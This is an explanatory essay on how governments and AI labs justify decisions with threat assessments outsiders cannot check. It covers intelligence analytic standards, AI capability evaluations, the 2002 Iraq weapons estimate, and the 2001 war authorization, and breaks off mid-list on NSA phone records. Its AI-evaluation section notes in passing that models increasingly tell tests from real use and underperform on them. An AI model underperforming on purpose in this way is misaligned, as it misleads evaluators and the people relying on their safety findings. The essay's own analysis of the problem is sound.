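# How governments and AI labs justify high-stakes decisions with threat assessments that outsiders cannot check

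## What makes a threat assessment impossible for outsiders to check

A threat assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe a danger is, made to inform a decision. Governments rely on threat assessments when they go to war, collect phone records or restrict exports. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now also use them to decide whether to release a new model and with what restrictions. In both cases, the people who make the assessment usually hold the evidence for it. The people who must accept or live with the decision (voters, legislators, judges, rival firms, foreign governments) see a summary at most. An assessment is unverifiable when those people cannot check it, though it may still be right and based on excellent evidence.

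The best-known modern failure of a threat assessment is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programs. In a more recent case, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, several AI developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Intelligence analysts and AI testers work very differently, and their assessments go wrong at different points.

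### How analysts build an intelligence assessment

Analysts start with sources such as an informant, an intercepted call, or a satellite photograph. They decide how far to trust each one, fill the gaps with assumptions, and make a judgment. For US agencies, the rules for this work are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive rests on a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate. ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007 and, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*, most recently revalidated the standards in June 2023.

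An informant may invent things for money or for a cause, an adversary may plant false information, and a true report may be years out of date. The directive therefore requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including motive and possible bias. Analysts must also separate reported information from their own assumptions, explain what would follow if a key assumption proved wrong, and weigh other explanations of the same facts. An analyst who skips that last step can reach a wrong conclusion from accurate sources, because a factory that could make chemical weapons could often make pesticide too.

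The directive ties the words analysts use for likelihood to seven percentage bands: "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Analysts separately rate their confidence, usually as high, moderate or low, based on how well the sources and reasoning support the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

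People confuse the probability of an event with analysts' confidence in that judgment. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that a 2007 directive had called for confidence levels without defining them. Agencies agreed on three labels (low, moderate and high) but not on the criteria, and many products seemed to default to "moderate". The 2015 revision did not end the confusion. The Iraq estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. As an example of a nonsensical pairing, the researchers describe a forecast, held with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a clearer method, with percentages for probability and letters for trust in the sources, but later dropped it. Listeners therefore learn less than they might think when an official announces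 "high confidence".

These rules are enforced almost entirely out of public view. ODNI periodically reviews finished work and prepares findings for Congress, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Someone watching a president's speech doesn't know how the underlying assessment fared in review or whether an analyst objected to it. The directive also binds only the agencies, so politicians who quote an assessment can leave out whatever they like.

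### How evaluators test an AI model

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with laboratory work. Developers report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, and compare them with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Evaluators first choose a task to stand in for the danger. For hacking, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system, or a set of questions with known answers. The task may measure something other than the danger. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a test can produce the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is supposed to cover. Audits have found such faults in widely used tests, including HarmBench,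 which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) showed that HarmBench's single score combines behaviors that do not vary together, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and refusing to help with something dangerous. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous requests.

The evaluators must then decide how much help to give the model. Drawing out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, can mean extra training, better instructions, software tools, or several copies working together. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should choose a type of attacker in advance and match the tools and time to that attacker, since a single short session cannot show what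 an organized group could do over months. Companies promise something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave one company 75% on this point because its framework listed the techniques and tied effort to attackers' resources but gave little detail on those resources.

Scoring can also be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that on R-Judge, a test of whether models recognize unsafe behavior, a rule that always answers "unsafe" outscored five of the models. The paper warns against relying on F1 alone, a common measure that gives no credit for correctly calling a safe case safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift results considerably.

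The largest inference is from the score to real harm. Ziosi and colleagues stress that these tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Making a pathogen also takes materials, practical skill and intent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes that it remains difficult to judge how much the material barriers still hold people back. The better measure is uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and they need qualified human participants.

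Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. They are too low when testers fail to elicit the model's full ability. They can also be too low because the model recognizes the test and underperforms, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. But scores often overstate how useful a model is for messy practical work. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which error is larger.

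### Four obstacles to an outside check

The traditional obstacle is the need to protect sources. If a government explains how it knows something, the adversary may find the informant or change its codes. This need is often genuine, but it also lets the government choose what the public sees. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), a study of the debate before the Iraq war, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann observed that only the White House has direct access to all US intelligence. It can publish the analyses that suit it and keep the others classified. Internal critics can leak, but leaks tend to come after the decision, and the public trusts them less than official statements.

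Commercial secrecy protects a company's methods from its competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but object that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer lets outsiders in, they add, it can largely control the timing, the scope and what the outsiders publish. Financial auditors have long worked with confidential records, so this obstacle looks like the easiest of the four to remove.

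Publishing the evidence can also be dangerous. The best proof that a model can help someone make a weapon is a transcript in which it does so, and that transcript is partly a set of instructions. Even a company with no competitors would have reason to keep it secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts would let outside evaluators spot wrong methods or misleading results, but might also reveal hazardous information. It suggests compromises such as redaction and restricted circulation of high-risk reports, which would still leave everyone outside a small group of approved readers having to trust that group.

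The last obstacle is the lack of a settled test, which would remain even if the claimant disclosed all its evidence. Two honest experts with the same transcripts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because the field has no agreed way to infer risk from evaluation scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends making the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations clear and ideally open to inspection. That would help, but a public test is easier to game. Intelligence assessments have the same gap when they concern intentions, because no instrument measures whether a foreign leader would use a weapon.

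These obstacles often occur together, and a claimant can cite one to hide another. Some results are too dangerous to publish, but a claimant could also give that reason to avoid revealing a weak result.

### Honest error, selective presentation and deception

A false alarm can come from honest error, selective presentation or deception, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. In honest error, the claimant reports what the evidence seemed to support, but the evidence or the reasoning was bad. In selective presentation, each statement may be true, or at least defensible, but the omissions make the overall account misleading. In deception, the claimant asserts something they know to be false. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two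 levels not yet feasible.

Selective presentation is probably the hardest to prove, because people who do it may sincerely deny lying. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed George W. Bush administration official who said of the claims about Iraqi weapons that "it was just a matter of emphasis".

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, whether deliberately or not. Kaufmann distinguishes it from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough. The claims may go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. They may assume the worst case on several largely unrelated questions. The claimant may apply a looser standard to alarming intelligence than to reassuring intelligence. The argument may also be circular, as when hostile intentions are taken as proof of weapons and the weapons as proof of the intentions. Outsiders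 need access to the files to judge plausibility or detect a double standard. They can often spot repeated worst-case assumptions and circular reasoning in public speeches, so these signs are more useful when the files are closed.

In the Iraq debate Kaufmann found all four. He traced the success of the campaign to five conditions:

- officials recast the question from containing Iraq to preventing an attack on Americans;
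- the White House controlled the release of intelligence;
- the presidency carried more authority than its critics;
- the press, the opposition and independent experts were weak checks;
- the September 11 attacks had left the public frightened.

All but the last are normal features of American politics, so he thought similar failures could recur, though he admitted that one case cannot show how often. Other scholars read the episode differently. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offers competing accounts of the part public debate played, and the book on threat inflation that Trevor Thrall co-edited compares four families of explanation without reaching a clear consensus on why the inflation worked.

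### What an independent check is worth

In an example with invented numbers, a claimant could raise an alarm in 1,000 situations, and the threat is real in 200 of them. The claimant warns in 90% of the real cases and 60% of the others, perhaps because missing a real threat ends careers and a false alarm rarely does. An independent checker examines each warning and confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

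| Situation | Threat real | Threat not real | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The claimant warns | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| The warning passes the check | 162 | 48 | 77% |
| The warning fails the check | 18 | 432 | 4% |

The unchecked warning raises the estimated probability of a real threat only from 20% to 27%. The claimant catches 90% of real threats but also warns in 60% of cases where there is no threat, so a warning is only 1.5 times as common in real cases as in false ones. That turns starting odds of 1 to 4 into 1.5 to 4. The check multiplies those odds by nine (90 divided by 10), bringing them to 13.5 to 4, or 77%.

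Whether to act also depends on the costs. Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting would avoid L, and the probability of the threat p. Doing nothing loses p × L on average, and acting costs C, so acting is justified when p is greater than C divided by L. If acting costs a tenth of the loss avoided, the ratio is 0.1 and both the 27% warning and the 77% warning justify action. If it costs half, only the 77% warning, which was checked, does. The ratio is low when AI companies add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a danger, and high when governments go to war.

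Checking a warning is useful even when the measure is cheap enough to justify at any probability above 10%. The prior probability of a threat is already 20%, so an unchecked warning does not change the decision to act. If the warning fails the check, the probability drops to 4% and the measure is no longer worthwhile. This happens in 450 of the 660 warnings, but 18 of those 450 threats are real and would go unaddressed.

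The result depends heavily on the checker's independence and on the probability a person starts with. Suppose the checker works from the claimant's own files and passes 60% of false warnings instead of 10%. A warning that passes is then only 36% likely to be true. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of negative results. Even with the checker who passes only 10% of false warnings, someone who starts at 2% instead of 20% reaches only about 22% after a pass, and could reasonably still oppose an expensive response.

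Costs can also change after the decision. Mandate drift is the use of a power, authorization or commitment for purposes beyond those that justified it. In the example, a measure that cost a tenth of the avoided loss when legislators approved it may spread until it costs half, while the probability behind it is still 27%. The measure then costs more than it is expected to save, but somebody would have to redo the calculation to notice. According to a chapter from the Cato Institute, few people do so partly because the groups that benefit from expansive security policies are concentrated and promote the threat, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, and because fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them. Outsiders who could not test the original claim will also have difficulty showing, years later, that the danger has passed.

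## Iraq's alleged weapons, 2002–2003

In the 1980s, Iraq under Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. After a US-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991, US agencies learned that his nuclear program had been far more advanced than they had thought. He spent the following years obstructing United Nations (UN) weapons inspectors, who left in December 1998. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and their search teams found no stockpiles.

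The suspicion was reasonable given that history, but officials presented it as established fact. Most of the doubts that might have led them to correct this remained classified.

### An estimate written in three weeks

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. By September 2002 the White House was already making its case against Iraq without one. That month, while Congress was debating military action, four Democratic senators asked for an estimate, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000. They finished this one in three weeks, though an Energy Department analyst put the normal time at four to six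 months.

The hurry affected the key judgments, the summary at the front and the only part many readers look at. One of them stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee it would have been more accurate to write "we assess that Baghdad has" them. A CIA nuclear analyst regretted an unqualified sentence about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa. A State Department analyst doubted that Iraq's drones were meant to spread germs, but said he never joined the Air Force's written dissent because the process moved so fast.

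Most of the analysts thought more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and much of the estimate's text came from earlier reports. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws. That seems right, because the agencies had made their worst mistakes, about aluminum tubes and mobile laboratories, before anyone asked for the estimate.

The classified text did record serious doubts. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department, which has the government's centrifuge experts, agreed with most agencies that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but thought the aluminum tubes were probably for something else. The Air Force's intelligence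 director thought the drones were mainly for reconnaissance. The agencies said they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile, although they estimated it at 100 to 500 metric tons. They had low confidence in their judgments on whether Saddam would attack the United States or share weapons with al-Qaeda, the possibilities that made war seem urgent.

INR's view that the African uranium reports were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the passage it disputed. Members of Congress could read the full document in a secure room, though by most accounts few read past the summary before they voted for war on October 10 and 11. Voters, foreign governments and outside experts could not read it.

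### Tubes, trucks and uranium

Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most U.S. intelligence agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. In 2004 Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to examine the intelligence failure. The commission's *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report, explains that analysts had asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and had set aside evidence that they suited rockets better. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. Kaufmann lists such circular reasoning among the signs of threat inflation.

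Of all the claims, this one was the easiest to check. Engineers could measure a tube, and the UN already had the 1996 declaration.

The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories was much harder to test. Almost all the reporting came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and shared the results with the US Defense Department, which circulated them without vetting him. CIA analysts could not interview him before the war. According to the WMD Commission, they gave his account too much weight because it matched what they already believed. Curveball publicly admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

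The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified another informant as a fabricator, but the agencies had no system for recalling bad reports, so his information still went into the estimate. The president's daily briefings also made the evidence look stronger than it was, because their headlines expressed no doubt and multiple articles based on one source looked like separate confirmations.

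The uranium claim rested partly on documents describing a sale by Niger. INR analysts suspected by October 2002 that the documents were fakes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, a summary of the Senate committee's findings. The CIA did not obtain and examine them until well after they became available, and it kept repeating the claim in the meantime.

### The public versions

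Within days of finishing the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified key judgments began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the public paper dropped the words "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the judgments declassified in 2003 and marks the passages that the CIA had left out of the public paper. These include dissents by the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) and the Air Force, and the admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs.

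The CIA told the public that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the Energy Department's specialists were among them, so readers could not tell that the best-qualified agency disagreed with the majority. The public paper also left out the judgment that Iraq seemed, for the moment, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The CIA released that judgment on October 7, in a letter to Senator Bob Graham, three days before the House voted.

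The British government had published its own dossier on September 24. Both the dossier and Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreword stated that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The claim came from a single informant relaying word from an Iraqi officer, and British intelligence assessors took it to mean short-range battlefield weapons. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that Iraqi missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus.

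Before the British government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons, Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons analysts on the Defence Intelligence Staff, objected in writing that its wording was too certain. His superiors replied that other intelligence settled the matter. Jones was not cleared to see that intelligence, so he could not check the claim even though that was his job. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew the intelligence as unreliable.

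Before addressing the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to strip weak material from his speech. Serious doubts about Curveball had spread within the intelligence agencies by then, but according to the WMD Commission nobody told Powell. He assured the council that every statement was "backed up by sources, solid sources", according to the transcript published by the National Security Archive. He then described the mobile laboratories from Curveball's account and cited another informant, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had discredited almost a year earlier. He was more open about the aluminum tubes, acknowledging that experts disagreed about their purpose. But he argued that they were for centrifuges and did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau rejected that explanation.

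None of the foreign ministers in the room could examine Powell's sources, but by then inspectors in Iraq were checking some of the same claims.

### What the inspectors found

In November 2002, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to readmit inspectors. The UN commission UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear questions. Inspections began on November 27, and by early 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550, all without notice (UNMOVIC, 2003). Iraq gave prompt access in virtually every case, and the inspectors saw no convincing evidence that it had advance warning.

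The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists a final total of 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. UNMOVIC found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which it began supervising the destruction of, and a few empty chemical warheads. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programs.

The IAEA checked the two most prominent nuclear claims. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on March 7 that investigators had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, and that the Niger documents were forgeries. The CIA accepted the finding about the documents four days later. An outside body with access to the evidence had therefore publicly corrected the US government before the war began.

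The inspections could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. Iraq had never accounted for all the material it held before 1991, and the inspectors had not shortened the list of unresolved items. *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003) reports that Blix warned in a June 2003 briefing against concluding that something exists just because it is unaccounted for. US officials had drawn roughly that conclusion, and Iraq's past concealment gave them some reason to do so.

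An example with invented numbers shows how much failed searches should have lowered officials' certainty. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons and gives inspectors a 70% chance of finding some if they exist. The official should be about 73% sure after one empty round of searches, and about 45% sure after a second that is equally thorough and independent of the first. If the official thinks Iraq hides weapons well, and so gives inspectors a smaller chance of success, the figure should fall more slowly. It should stay at 90% only if the official believes inspectors could never find anything, which would make inspections pointless.

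Hans Blix told the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, that the remaining inspection tasks would take months, but the inspectors did not get that time. Blix (2003), *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, records that inspections continued through March 17, that the UN withdrew its international staff the next day, and that the war began on March 19. On March 17 Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. The UN Secretary-General withdrew the inspectors because an attack was coming; Iraq did not expel them.

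### What each inquiry could examine

Five major inquiries followed. Some had access to secret files that the public still has not seen, but most were limited in what they could investigate.

| Inquiry | What it could examine | What it did not cover | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | US analysts and their underlying reports | How officials used the intelligence, which it postponed | Most key judgments were overstated or unsupported |
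| Butler, July 2004 | British intelligence files and officials | The political decision to go to war | The dossier stretched the intelligence to its limits, without deliberate distortion |
| Iraq Survey Group, September 2004 | Iraqi sites, documents and captured officials | How US agencies had reached their judgments | Iraq had no stockpiles, but Saddam hoped to resume once sanctions ended |
| WMD Commission (Silberman-Robb), March 2005 | All documents that US agencies had used, including the president's briefings on Iraq's weapons | How policymakers used the intelligence | Poor collection and analysis caused the errors |
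| Chilcot, July 2016 | British government papers, including Blair's notes to Bush | US decision-making, except as British records showed it | Officials presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and war was not yet a last resort |

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led search team, was able to check the claims inside Iraq. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear program after 1991 and that the tubes were best explained by rocket production. It also learned that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, so even a well-placed spy might have missed the truth. The WMD Commission blamed the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, rather than for missing the truth.

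Lord Butler, a retired head of the British civil service, found that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapons it referred to. Sir John Chilcot, another retired official, had the broadest remit of the five. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier, but he criticized the intelligence chiefs for not telling Blair clearly that their evidence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was producing weapons, although Blair's foreword claimed it had.

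The inquiries took longest to assess politicians' conduct. The Senate committee did not finish examining whether Bush had misused the intelligence until 2008, so American voters chose a president in November 2004 without an official finding on the question. The Chilcot inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion. The Heritage Foundation noted that the Senate committee also did not examine its own prewar oversight.

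### Pressure on analysts, or overselling by politicians

When the Senate committee released its report in July 2004, its two leaders publicly disagreed about whether officials had pressured analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, saw no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst. The senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, stressed that officials had already announced their conclusions in public. Many analysts told the committee they had felt pressure, especially from the Defense Department, over links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Officials repeatedly sent them back to old reports to look for connections they might have missed.

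The case that policymakers pressured the intelligence agencies relies mostly on timing. In 1997 the agencies had found no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but by October 2002 most of them were sure it was. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies. Jessica Mathews (2004), the endowment's president, pointed out that senior officials had demanded raw intelligence and set up a separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon, and she accused the Senate committee of denying the obvious.

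The WMD Commission, however, reported that analysts universally denied having changed a judgment under political pressure. Those denials are not conclusive, since few analysts would admit to it, and some may not have noticed how much the mood around them affected their work. There are other reasons to doubt that pressure was the main cause of the errors. Curveball's reports reached the agencies well before 2002, and intelligence services in countries whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Analysts also reported the most pressure over Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda, where they largely kept to their judgments, and less over the weapons, where they were wrong.

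The evidence that officials oversold the intelligence is much stronger. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes the committee's later work, which compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time. The committee found that this intelligence did not support several specific claims about Iraq's weapons, so faulty intelligence could not excuse them. Many statements on the nuclear program matched the intelligence estimate but left out the disagreement among agencies. Claims that Saddam was ready to give weapons to terrorists contradicted what the analysts had written. Most Republicans on the committee rejected the report, partly because Democrats had made similar claims in 2002.

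Analysts probably made honest errors about the weapons and were too confident in their summary, and politicians probably then removed more of the doubts and added dangers that the analysts had not found. The public had not seen the full estimate, so at the time it could not tell the analysts' errors from the politicians' changes.

### The war's aims after the weapons

Congress had authorized force for two purposes, to defend the United States against the threat from Iraq and to enforce UN resolutions. When searchers found no stockpiles, Bush changed his emphasis. From late 2003 he increasingly described the war in speeches as a way to bring democracy to the Middle East, an aim he had mentioned before the invasion but had not made his main public argument. In his January 2004 State of the Union address he referred to "weapons of mass destruction-related program activities". After the Iraq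 Survey Group reported, he argued that Saddam had kept the knowledge and the intent to make weapons and could have resumed making them later. The group's findings supported this, but they described a much more distant danger than the one he had presented to Congress.

US troops stayed until December 2011, and some returned in 2014. The authorization for the war remained in force until Congress repealed it in December 2025, more than 22 years after the government it targeted fell. President Barack Obama's administration cited it in 2014 as a basis for fighting Islamic State, a group that did not exist in that form when Congress voted. President Donald Trump's first administration cited it in 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. These later uses are a plain case of mandate drift, which Congress made easier by setting no expiry date.

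### A lesson for AI policy, and the objections to it

In July 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued that the invasion holds lessons for AI policy. One faction in Republican politics had wanted to remove Saddam since the late 1990s, but it had to compete with more cautious groups. Although Iraq was not involved in the September 11 attacks, they made that faction's general outlook more persuasive, and its members already had a plan. The public was not calling for an invasion before the administration began to argue for one. People outside the administration then deferred to it too readily, partly because much of the evidence was classified.

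Shlegeris infers that an AI disaster short of human extinction could lead to drastic policies that do not directly address the disaster. For example, it could give power to people who worry mainly about AI systems taking over. These people might also choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly, as the Bush administration did when it dismissed most of the Iraqi army. He cautions that he is not an expert on the war.

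One reader replied that the United States has fought many wars since 1945, so an explanation should cover all of them and not depend on the events of 2001. Shlegeris answered that most of those wars responded to someone else's aggression, and the reader countered with Panama and Grenada. Another reader thought Shlegeris had overlooked oil. Both readers point to long-standing motives, which do not easily explain why the invasion came in 2003 and not in 1998, when the same faction was already asking for it. The reader who raised oil also suggested that officials had wanted to invade earlier but lacked an acceptable opportunity, which supports Shlegeris's argument.

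A more damaging objection to the analogy is that an AI disaster may have no villain. Americans who opposed the war risked sounding as if they were defending Saddam or did not care about September 11. One commenter expected an AI accident to be more like the 2018 bridge collapse in Italy, after which people argued about blame but felt free to disagree. The objection limits the analogy considerably for accidents, but matters much less if terrorists or a hostile government use an AI model to cause harm.

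Other readers doubted that anyone can predict which faction a shock will help. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model in early 2025, supporters of export controls on chips had good arguments that it proved them right, but one commenter thought it helped those who wanted fewer restrictions. Another pointed out that 15 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were Saudi citizens, yet nobody had a plan to invade Saudi Arabia because the United States depended on its oil. A crisis seems to favor ideas that are both ready and feasible, and that would apply to AI safety researchers' ideas too.

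Congress authorized the Iraq war in October 2002, but weapons inspectors did not start work until late November. By the time their searches began to weaken the case for war, the administration already had its authority and no longer needed to persuade anyone who might have changed their mind. Lawmakers responding to an AI disaster could repeat the mistake if they grant broad powers before independent investigators report. They could avoid it by making the powers temporary and requiring a new vote once the findings are in.

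## The 2001 war authorization and the NSA's phone records program

The authorization for the Iraq war outlasted a threat that turned out not to exist. Presidents and their lawyers also stretched two earlier laws, which Congress passed in the weeks after September 11, 2001, in response to a plainly real threat. The first, the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), is the legal basis for the war against al-Qaeda. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, used Section 215 of the second, the Patriot Act, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

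### From al-Qaeda to "associated forces"

On September 12, 2001, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft resolution authorizing force against the attackers. According to Grimmett's *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2006), the draft would also have let the president use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress dropped that part. The law it passed on September 14 lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he "determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided the terrorist attacks", or who harbored them, to prevent further attacks by the same people. The president can make that determination using secret intelligence, and the law sets no end date or geographical limit.

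The words "associated forces" do not appear in the 2001 authorization, though Congress used them in a 2011 law on military detention. Government lawyers took the idea from the law of war, which lets a country fight groups that join its enemy's side. *Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed, 2018), a Congressional Research Service memo, summarizes the test as officials described it before the campaign against Islamic State. A group had to be working in some coordination with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and sharing their ideology was not enough.

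Islamic State did not fit that test easily. In 2004 the government determined that al-Qaeda in Iraq was either part of al-Qaeda or an associated force. That group later renamed itself Islamic State, and by 2014 it had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. President Barack Obama's administration argued that the split did not end the president's authority, because the group had never stopped fighting the United States, and that Congress had endorsed the campaign by funding it. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they extended a law about the September 11 attackers to a war against al-Qaeda's rival.

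The Congressional Research Service's *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, published when the law was nearly 12 years old, identified 30 publicly disclosed cases of presidents relying on it. An encyclopedia article, *Authorization for Use of Military Force of 2001*, reports that CRS had counted 37 citations as of May 2016, for actions in 14 countries and on the high seas. *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office, puts the number of groups targeted under the law at more than half a dozen, including al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

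These counts are a poor measure of fighting, because some of the citations cover training missions, such as one in Georgia, or detention at Guantanamo Bay. Weed also found that presidents usually claimed their constitutional powers first and cited the law as support. Their notices grew longer and harder to decipher over the years, and a member of Congress reading one might not be able to tell which authority the president was relying on for a particular strike.

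In 2013 the Pentagon declined to publish the names of the associated forces, saying a group could use its place on the list to build its reputation. Its top lawyer listed the groups publicly in 2015. When an Army captain sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had never authorized the war on Islamic State, a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether he was right.

Supporters of the law reply that Congress knew what was happening. At a U.S. House hearing, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, cited hundreds of briefings and hearings and years of funding. He also said that 90% of current House members were not there when Congress passed the two authorizations. Funding is weak evidence of consent, because a member who votes against it risks cutting off troops already in combat.

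### Where the war authorizations stand

When Congress repealed the 2002 Iraq authorization, it also repealed the one for the 1991 Gulf War. According to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), the House voted for repeal every year from 2019 through 2022 and the Senate passed its own bill in 2023, but the two chambers did not enact the same text until both attached it to the annual defense bill. Congress had not repealed a war authorization since 1971.

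The 2001 law is still in force. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations*, sent to Congress in February 2026, recorded "No change" in the law's scope or in the groups it covers. It also recorded that US forces had kept operating in Iraq after the repeal of the Iraq laws. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, backed that repeal because it believed the Iraq laws had achieved their purposes long ago, but it regards the 2001 law as still necessary against al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In December 2025, Representatives Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the 2001 law, which Roll Call called a long shot.

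### How "relevant" came to mean nearly every call

After September 11, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the NSA to collect phone records without court approval. The records, known as metadata, show which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In 2006, after newspapers had exposed parts of the surveillance, the administration began collecting the phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations.

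Congress had amended Section 215 that March so that the records had to be "relevant to an authorized investigation". Members meant this as a safeguard. The government's argument for satisfying it with everyone's records ran as follows:

1. The FBI has open investigations into al-Qaeda and similar groups.
2. Members of those groups make phone calls, so phone companies hold records of them.
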